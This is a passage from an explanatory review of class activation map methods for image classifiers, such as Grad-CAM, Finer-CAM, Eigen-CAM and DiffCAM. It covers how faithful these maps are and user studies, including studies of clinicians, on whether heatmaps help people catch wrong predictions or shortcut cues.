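| Dataset | Relative drop, Grad-CAM | Relative drop, Finer-CAM | Localization, Grad-CAM | Localization, Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds-525 | 0.174 | 0.192 | – | – |
| CUB | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.582 | 0.629 |
| Stanford Cars | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.561 | 0.565 |
| Aircraft | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| FishVista | 0.177 | 0.193 | – | – |

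The gains are small but consistent. The relative drop rose in 29 of 30 comparisons across all three map methods and two sets of features, the second from a model called DINOv2. The ordinary deletion score, which tracks only the target class, hardly changed.

The relative drop is somewhat biased towards the method, because it measures the same kind of difference that the map is built from. On Birds-525, comparing with the runner-up class alone gave the highest relative drop, 0.198, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison optimizes the measure directly. Comparing with the fourth-ranked class gave 0.174, no better than plain Grad-CAM, so the result depends a good deal on which class is used for comparison.

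Better localization isn't evidence of faithfulness. If two seabirds share a beach background, subtraction removes the beach from the map. This is correct if the map is meant to show what separates the two birds, but the beach may still have raised the logits of both.

Eshghi and colleagues conclude that when classes are similar, an explanation should often show why the network chose this class over the closest alternative. There is less evidence that such comparisons help explain errors. Finer-CAM's published failure cases often involve misclassified images, on which Grad-CAM highlighted large areas outside the object and Finer-CAM did no better. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method can't interpret such decisions effectively. However, a highlight outside the object might correctly show what led the network to the wrong prediction.

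### One rival, or all of them

Comparing a class with only one other ignores the rest, so researchers have also tried combining several. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) compares three methods. Mean contrast subtracts the average map of all other classes, max contrast subtracts only the map of the highest-scoring other class, and weighted contrast subtracts an average that gives more weight to more probable classes.

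Mean contrast produces maps very similar to Grad-CAM's. *DiffGradCAM* (Piland, Sweet and Czajka, 2025) compared the two methods on 5,000 ImageNet images and four networks, after scaling every map to the range 0 to 1. The mean squared difference was below 0.001 for all four networks, or a typical difference of at most about 0.03 per pixel. Max contrast differed far more, with a mean squared difference of 0.086 on ResNet-50.

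Piland and colleagues take the match as a sign that mean contrast can safely replace Grad-CAM on ordinary networks. The match also means that mean contrast hardly helps distinguish similar classes, because the average of the other 999 classes has little in common with a single class such as malamute.

The result bears on the channel shift too. With C classes, subtracting the average of the other classes' weights gives

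w_k^c − (1/(C − 1)) Σ_{j≠c} w_k^j = (C/(C − 1)) (w_k^c − w̄_k)

where w̄_k is the channel's average weight over all classes. Apart from a constant factor, this is the centred weight. If centring barely changes the maps, these four networks can't have had much of a shift to begin with. That is what the argument about gradient descent and weight decay predicted for large ImageNet classifiers.

Max contrast produces exactly opposite maps for the top two classes, so the second map adds no information to the first, and neither shows anything about the third-ranked class.

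For weighted contrast, the weight of a rival s is its probability divided by the combined probability of all the rivals, P_s / (1 − P_c). Wang and Wang prove that the resulting Grad-CAM map is proportional to the one computed from the softmax probability. The formula for the gradient of softmax gives the constant:

Σ_s (∂P_c/∂S_s) M_s = P_c (1 − P_c) [M_c − Σ_{s≠c} (P_s / (1 − P_c)) M_s]

The expression in square brackets is the weighted contrast, so a Grad-CAM map taken after softmax already compares classes. The map is misleadingly faint when the prediction is confident, and dividing by P_c(1 − P_c) corrects this. With two classes, the result is the difference map.

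Wang and Wang tested the maps by blurring the parts of an image where the map for a class was negative and leaving the positive parts sharp. They used only images on which the second most probable class had a probability above 10%, and measured each of the top two classes' share of their combined probability. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated the test in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*. The table gives the results, in percent, for Grad-CAM and VGG-16 on CUB.

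| Study and class mapped | Share before blurring | Share after, ordinary map | Share after, weighted contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, top class | 71.0 | 75.2 | 84.5 |
| Original, runner-up | 29.0 | 40.6 | 77.6 |
| Repeat, top class | 71.2 | 74.7 | 85.8 |
| Repeat, runner-up | 28.8 | 46.1 | 75.9 |

Keeping the regions from the runner-up's ordinary map still left the runner-up behind on average, but keeping those from its weighted contrast put it well ahead. The regions from the weighted contrast evidently help the network tell the two birds apart.

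Eriksson and colleagues note that this outcome is expected, because the test measures probability and the map is built from probability. On images where the second-most-likely class had a probability below 10%, the two maps performed almost the same (98.1% for the ordinary map and 97.9% for the contrast map), partly because the many low-probability classes cancel each other out.

### Choosing a rival without the true label

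When a model misclassifies an image, the natural class to compare with the predicted one is the true class. The difference map then shows which parts of the image favoured the wrong class over the right one. Eriksson and colleagues suggest this comparison for misclassified images even when one class dominates. But it requires the true label, so it is possible only in an audit of labelled data.

Finding the runner-up doesn't require a label, because the network's logits rank the classes. This map sums to the predicted class's lead over the runner-up. The logits already give the size of that lead, so the map only adds which parts of the image it came from.

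However, the runner-up may not be the true class. When Zhou and colleagues' rebuilt GoogLeNet made an error, the true class was missing from the next four ranked classes more than a third of the time. A radiologist could instead compare the prediction with each plausible diagnosis.

Williamson and colleagues' method, CASE, instead uses as rivals the three classes that the network most often confused with the target class on a labelled validation set, so a new image needs no label. It then averages the rivals' gradients and removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction as that average.

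This differs from subtraction. In the small network, the dog weights (2, 0) and the cat weights (0, 2) are already at right angles, so CASE leaves image B's dog map unchanged. The map shows none of the cat evidence, although "cat" lost by only one unit, and its total does not equal that margin.

CASE was the only one of six methods to pass the overlap test on all four networks. On ResNet-50, masking the top 5% of pixels lowered the probability by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, a difference that was not significant. On VGG-19, the probability fell more with LayerCAM (0.154) than with CASE (0.132). All of these results come from correctly classified images, so they don't show how well CASE explains errors.

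### Eigen-CAM

Eigen-CAM avoids the choice of class altogether. Bany Muhammad and Yeasin (2020), in *Eigen-CAM*, build the map from the main pattern in the last feature maps. The method looks for one weight per channel, v_k, such that the weighted sums

E(x, y) = Σ_k v_k f_k(x, y)

have the largest possible sum of squares over all positions, while the squares of the weights add up to 1. This is the first component of a singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the dominant pattern in a table of numbers. The formula looks like that of a class activation map, but the weights come from the image's own features and not from the classifier.

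On image B, channel 1 has one value of 1.5 and channel 2 has one value of 1, at different positions. The best weights are 1 and 0, so the map is 1.5, 0, 0, 0. It highlights the top left, as the dog map does. Swapping the dog and cat weights would make the network correctly predict "cat", but it would not change the Eigen-CAM map.

Bany Muhammad and Yeasin present this independence as a strength. They argue that other methods implicitly assume the classifier is correct and produce wrong or distorted maps when it isn't, whereas Eigen-CAM is robust to classification errors. In one of their two misclassified examples, VGG-16 gave "dogsled" a probability of 54.3% and "collie" 13.3%, and Eigen-CAM highlighted the collie. In the other, the top prediction was "stole" at 15.3%, and Eigen-CAM highlighted a Windsor tie, the network's third-ranked class.

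The claim is true for finding the object, but a map that doesn't depend on the prediction can't explain that prediction. The highlighted collie may have been evidence for "dogsled", for "collie" or for both, and the map would be the same in each case. *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) likewise notes that Eigen-CAM does not reflect the contribution to the class prediction.

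Eigen-CAM maps also stayed almost identical in two adversarial examples, where small changes to the pixels made VGG-16 predict a different class. Because the maps barely changed, they can't show why the prediction changed.

Even the advantage in localization is uncertain. The reported localization error for VGG-16 is 47.67% with Eigen-CAM and 56.51% with Grad-CAM, but the Grad-CAM figure includes classification errors, while the Eigen-CAM figure apparently counts only errors in box placement, over the whole validation set. Grad-CAM's error was 37.5% on correctly classified images alone. Objects in misclassified images may be harder to localize, so neither comparison shows which method places its boxes better.

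In *CAManim*, Kaczmarek, Miguel and colleagues (2023) applied ten map methods to a photograph of a cat and a dog. With "cat" as the target class, Eigen-CAM, which does not use the target class, highlighted the dog. They checked the map with a masking test called ROAD, which blurs the pixels that the map ranks lowest and, separately, those it ranks highest. The score was negative, meaning that blurring the low-ranked pixels reduced the network's confidence in "cat" more than blurring the high-ranked ones.

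Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that Eigen-CAM works well on pictures with a single subject. When a picture has several subjects, the second or third component may correspond to the cat, but the user has to choose that component, which requires knowing the answer beforehand.

Eigen-CAM can also highlight parts of a picture that have no effect on any class's score, as it did in Taimeskhanov and colleagues' experiment with a network that could not use the bottom of the picture.

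### DiffCAM

A comparison can also be with other images instead of another class. Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *DiffCAM* (2025), ask how an image's features differ from those of a reference group. Let z be the list of pooled channel values for the image, μ the average of these lists over the group, and S a matrix that records how much the channels vary within the group and how they vary together. The channel weights are

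w = S⁻¹(z − μ)

and the map is again the weighted sum of the feature maps. A channel gets a large weight if the image differs from the group there and the group itself varies little. In practice, the method adds a small constant to the diagonal of S to keep the inversion stable.

Image B has pooled values of 1.5 in channel 1 and 1 in channel 2. Suppose correctly classified cats average 0.5 and 2, and the two channels vary equally and independently among them. The weights are then proportional to 1 and −1, and the map is 1.5, 0, 0, −1. This cat has more of channel 1 and less of channel 2 than the average correctly classified cat.

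What the map shows depends on which classes the image is compared with. Using all other classes shows what is distinctive about the image in general, while using one rival class shows what separates the image from that class. For ImageNet, Li and colleagues compare an image's features with the averages of the 100 most similar classes.

The comparison most relevant to errors is between an image and its own class. The researchers compared handwritten zeros that a network had misread, mostly as sixes, with the zeros in the training set. The maps highlighted breaks in the loop and extra curves or dots. The researchers suspect that these oddities were the main causes of the errors, which seems plausible and could help someone decide which training images to add. Like the difference map for the true class, this comparison requires a label identifying the misread digit as a zero.

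DiffCAM doesn't use the classifier's weights, so it can highlight an unusual feature that the last layer ignores. For example, an odd dot may make a zero unusual without having made the network predict "six". Blurring or erasing the dot and running the network again would test whether it did. DiffCAM also has trouble showing a missing feature. If a channel that is normally active for zeros is inactive across the whole image, it adds nothing to the map, however large its weight.

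The published tests of DiffCAM mostly measure how well its maps locate the relevant part of an image. With a ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet photographs, DiffCAM's overlap with the object's box was 0.534, compared with 0.528 for Grad-CAM and 0.535 for LayerCAM. On chest radiographs with marked areas of possible pneumonia, DiffCAM scored 0.492 for matching those areas and Grad-CAM scored 0.467, where 1 would be perfect. In a ROAD masking test on 1,000 ImageNet images, DiffCAM was competitive with the other methods.

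## Whether people can spot wrong predictions from the maps

Many people who display a heatmap beside a prediction hope that users can decide whether to trust the prediction by looking at where the highlight falls. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes the hope that heatmaps could help doctors see whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant ones.

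The way software computes the map gives little reason to expect that people can spot wrong predictions from it, because a wrong prediction usually comes with a map of supporting evidence too. Viewers could catch a mistake from the map only if the maps of right and wrong predictions looked different. The maps could differ in strength, but scaling them for display usually removes that difference. A highlight that misses the animal can be a clue, but if a network confuses two breeds of dog, the evidence for both breeds will normally be on the dog.

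Someone who sees a cat in the photograph knows that the prediction "dog" is wrong, with or without a heatmap. A study of heatmaps therefore has to distinguish between what people learn from the map and what they can already see in the photograph.

### Judging predictions without class names

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021; not the group that developed CALM) tried to do this by hiding the class names. That solves only half of the problem for everyday objects, so they also used the bird species in CUB, which most people can't tell apart. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, covering Grad-CAM and three other kinds of explanation.

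In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. The table gives the percentage of predictions that participants believed when the explanation was a Grad-CAM map.

| Images | Correct predictions believed | Incorrect predictions believed |
|---|---|---|
| CUB | 72.4 | 67.2 |
| ImageNet | 70.8 | 55.2 |

Participants believed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but on the birds the difference was only about 5 percentage points. Suppose the same rates held for a bird classifier that is right 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 predictions, participants would believe 579 of the 800 right ones and 134 of the 200 wrong ones. Their judgement would be almost useless as a filter, because 81% of the predictions they believed would be right, and so would 77% of the 287 they doubted.

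Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, meaning that people who receive an explanation tend to believe the prediction. The study had no group without maps, because the class names were hidden and such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. It therefore can't show how much of the trust came from the maps and how much from a general readiness to believe the computer.

In a harder task, participants saw the maps for four classes side by side and chose which class they thought was correct and which they thought the network had predicted. The table gives the percentage of right answers with Grad-CAM. Random guessing would give 25%.

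| Images and question | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, which class is correct? | 71.2 | 26.4 |
| CUB, which class did the network predict? | 69.2 | 53.6 |
| ImageNet, which class is correct? | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| ImageNet, which class did the network predict? | 48.0 | 35.6 |

When the network misidentified a bird, participants picked the correct species about as often as they would have by guessing, but they picked the network's choice twice as often. We would expect this from maps that show the network's evidence. They contain some information about what the network predicted, but very little about whether it was right.

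Participants had trouble identifying even the network's choice from some maps. Another method in the study, BagNet, computes a map for each class and predicts the class whose map has the largest sum, much as a network with average pooling and one linear layer does. To identify the prediction, participants only had to pick the most strongly coloured of four maps. On misclassified birds they did so 30.0% of the time, apparently because the maps of the leading classes looked similar.

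### Adding a map to a label and a confidence score

Real users normally see the class name, and often the network's probability as well. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether also seeing a map helps, with 320 people who had no special expertise.

Each participant saw photographs with a ResNet-34's label and confidence score and decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else. Other groups also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object without using the classifier, or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. Each group had about 30 people. The researchers chose equal numbers of correctly classified and misclassified natural photographs, from ImageNet as a whole and from its 120 dog breeds. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

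| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong | Dogs, network right | Dogs, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.62 | 60.80 | 75.14 | 41.71 |
| Grad-CAM map | 89.14 | 59.38 | 77.85 | 39.47 |
| Map of the prominent object | 83.77 | 60.42 | 71.17 | 46.18 |
| Three training images | 89.28 | 63.33 | 79.56 | 33.01 |

With a Grad-CAM map, people accepted more of the right predictions and also slightly more of the wrong ones. The differences on wrong predictions are only one or two points, too small to conclude that the maps did harm, but there is no sign that the maps helped people catch errors. People who saw the map that didn't depend on the classifier did at least as well at catching errors, and on dogs they did better, mostly because they rejected more predictions of every kind.

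A second check would be most valuable for confident errors. Among wrong predictions with a probability of at least 80%, people without a map caught 43.16% on ImageNet and 25.86% on dogs, while people with a Grad-CAM map caught 40.19% and 19.59%.

The maps did much better when Nguyen and colleagues estimated accuracy on the natural mix of ImageNet images, in which most predictions are right. Accepting every prediction above the best confidence threshold gave 80.79%, people with only the confidence score reached 84.79%, and people with heatmaps reached up to 88.77%. However, the breakdown suggests that the heatmaps' gain of about 4 points came from reassurance. When the network was right with high confidence, people accepted the label 92.23% of the time without a map and 98.02% with Grad-CAM. The map of the prominent object raised acceptance to 95.69%, so part of the reassurance didn't depend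 on any information about the classifier.

The similar training images helped people most with catching errors on ImageNet. In one example, the network had labelled a bird "lorikeet", but the training images showed real lorikeets with clearly different colours. Heatmaps don't offer this comparison, and Nguyen and colleagues observe that they often highlighted the main object whether or not the network was right. On dogs, the training images made people worse at catching errors, because breeds that the network confuses also tend to look alike to a layperson.

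Knowing how the method works might help people spot wrong predictions. Eleven machine learning researchers took the same ImageNet test, which included images altered to fool the network. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.00% of the time, and the six who used training images were right 76.67% of the time. Both groups were tiny, and no experts took the test without explanations, so the results are weak evidence of what the maps added.

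Highlighting the object more accurately doesn't seem to help people judge predictions either. On correctly classified images, the correlation between how well a Grad-CAM map covered the object and how often people judged the prediction correctly was at most 0.22. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between coverage and participants' confidence in a prediction.

### Doctors reading scans

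Specialists may see more in a medical heatmap than laypeople see in a heatmap of a bird. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of studies with clinicians, found a gap between clinicians' opinions of heatmaps and the effect of heatmaps on their decisions. In one study, 97 clinicians from several specialties rated Grad-CAM highly for trust and understandability. But in a study of 35 neurosurgeons, diagnostic accuracy was 82.5% without help, 87.7% with the network's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap, so nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction. When an explanation led the surgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time. The heatmaps in that study came from SmoothGrad, which averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the image, so the result may not apply exactly to class activation maps.

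*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) reports a more favourable result. Experts received explanations in terms of named features and could correct any features the model had got wrong. Accuracy was 75% without heatmaps and 81.7% with them. The sample was too small to establish that the heatmaps helped (p = 0.09, one-sided), and the average doesn't show whether any benefit came on the model's errors or on its correct predictions.

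Heatmaps can also lead doctors to reject a correct prediction. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a malignant lesion that its network classified correctly. Seven of eight readers thought the map highlighted the wrong region, and seven of the eight kept their original diagnosis of "benign". This is one of four cases the researchers picked as controversial, and the readers might have kept their diagnosis without a map. Still, the map looked wrong to most readers although the prediction was right, which is the opposite of what people hope for from heatmaps.

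Measuring what the map contributes requires comparing people who see only the prediction with people who also see the map. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* uses this design for genetic syndromes, showing each participant 18 photographs of faces. It also records each participant's answer before and after the network's prediction appears. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) also records a first diagnosis, but then shows the prediction, the confidence score and the Grad-CAM map together. Its design can therefore show when readers change their minds, but not whether the map was the reason.

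Most medical papers with heatmaps include no such test. None of the 14 studies in the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* measured the effect of explanations on readers or their workflow. In the wider review *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, 28% of studies had experts or users assess the explanations in some way.

### Maps compared with radiologists' markings

Comparing the maps with outlines that radiologists have drawn takes much less work. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) did this for ten conditions and seven heatmap methods in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same images to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best of the automatic methods. Averaged over the ten conditions, its overlap with the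 reference was 26.6% lower than the second group's, and its highest point fell inside the reference 29.4% less often.

The gap was widest for small or oddly shaped findings, and for lung lesions the overlap was 76.2% lower. For two conditions, Grad-CAM overlapped the reference more than the radiologists did. The maps could be misplaced even when the network classified well. It detected support devices such as tubes and pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's peak fell on the device only 35.7% of the time.

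These comparisons cover only images on which the network was right, so they don't test whether a misplaced map signals an error. In a separate analysis that included the errors, overlap across all ten conditions rose with the network's confidence (a rank correlation of 0.285). Saporta and colleagues suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use when the network reports a condition with high confidence.

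It would be a mistake to read much into this correlation.

For false alarms, the radiologists marked nothing, so the overlap is zero whatever the map looks like. Part of the correlation therefore probably reflects only that confident predictions are more often right, and the correlation does not show that a confident false alarm will have a strange map.

Chapagai and colleagues examined false alarms directly in a study of three hospital sites. They found a similar gap in localization. On 520 findings, the peak of the DenseNet's Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for points that radiologists chose. They also measured how concentrated the maps were on the chest, with a value of 1 meaning no more concentrated than an even spread. At every site, the median was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct reports and false alarms, and fewer than 3%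 of all reports fell below 1.

A doctor who dismissed reports with highlights away from the chest would therefore dismiss hardly any, whether the predictions were right or wrong. This is a coarse test, since a radiologist might notice that a highlight inside the lung sits on healthy tissue. Chapagai and colleagues didn't test human readers, so they can't say how often that would happen. They cite a randomized study of clinicians in which explanations failed to offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

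In *Comparative evaluation of CAM methods for enhancing explainability in veterinary radiography*, Dusza, Banzato and colleagues (2025) asked three veterinarians to compare 11 kinds of map on radiographs of dogs, telling them which condition each map was for. The veterinarians chose the best map and scored the others by how closely they resembled it. The average scores ranged from 1.86 to 2.57 out of 5, and no method was best throughout. The study doesn't separate correct from incorrect predictions or ask the veterinarians to find errors, so it isn't direct evidence of whether maps reveal errors.

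The study suggests that veterinarians' ratings of these maps can be noisy. The network was a ResNet-18, which normally ends in average pooling and one linear layer. If the maps came from its last feature maps, as the paper's remarks about a 7-by-7 grid imply, Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM should have produced identical pictures. Yet the veterinarians gave them average scores of 2.11 and 1.47 for one lung condition, a difference Dusza and colleagues report as statistically significant.

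### Maps that expose a shortcut

The strongest argument for heatmaps is that they can show when a network relies on something it shouldn't, such as a watermark or the background. Selvaraju and colleagues documented an example in a network trained to tell doctors from nurses, although they needed image counts and retraining as well as the maps to establish that it relied on gender.

The researchers in that audit had an easier task than the participants in the user studies. They had labels, so they didn't have to judge from the maps which predictions were wrong. They could also look for a pattern across several errors and test their suspicion by changing the training data. The radiologist who examined the breast MRI network's false alarms in Kapsner and colleagues' study had the first two of these advantages.

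In medicine, the suspicious cue may be a surgical staple, a pen mark on the skin or an artifact from one type of scanner. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* lists such highlights among the ways heatmaps mislead. But they don't always mislead, since the network may really have used the staple.

Saporta and colleagues explain that a highlight in the wrong place may come from a faithful map of a network that relies on the wrong cue, or from an unfaithful map of a network that relies on the right one. Both the map and the network may also be at fault, and the map alone can't show which case applies. Someone who assumes that the map is faithful could throw away a good network. One can test whether the network relies on the staple by covering it and running the network again, with the usual caution about what replaces the covered pixels, or by comparing the network's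 accuracy on images with and without staples.

Some shortcuts are also hard to see in any heatmap. A difference in overall brightness between two scanners isn't confined to one part of the image. Other cues lie in the same place as the legitimate evidence. For example, a chest radiograph network might rely on a feature of the lungs that is typical of one hospital's patients, and its maps would look reasonable. The review warns of an "illusion of interpretability" when a map happens to agree with a doctor's expectations.

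*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study of whether explanations help people detect a classifier's bias. Participants learned how a classifier behaves from examples and then predicted its decisions. One task used a classifier of huskies and wolves, a standard test for finding biases. The classifier had got half of the examples wrong, so participants couldn't succeed just by recognising the animals. Some participants received explanations with the examples, some received none, and some received uninformative ones as a control. The uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting the classifier's decisions than no explanation did.

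Heatmaps are better suited to this task than to spotting errors, because the task is to find out what the network responds to, not whether it is right. The task also shows why faithfulness matters to an auditor, who may do worse with a bad map than with none.

If a new image has no label, a highlight on a pen mark is a good reason to look at the scan again and to test the network on other images with pen marks. But it isn't enough to reject the prediction, as the breast ultrasound case illustrates. A highlight on the lung is little reason to accept the prediction, because false reports in Chapagai and colleagues' study usually also came with a highlight there.
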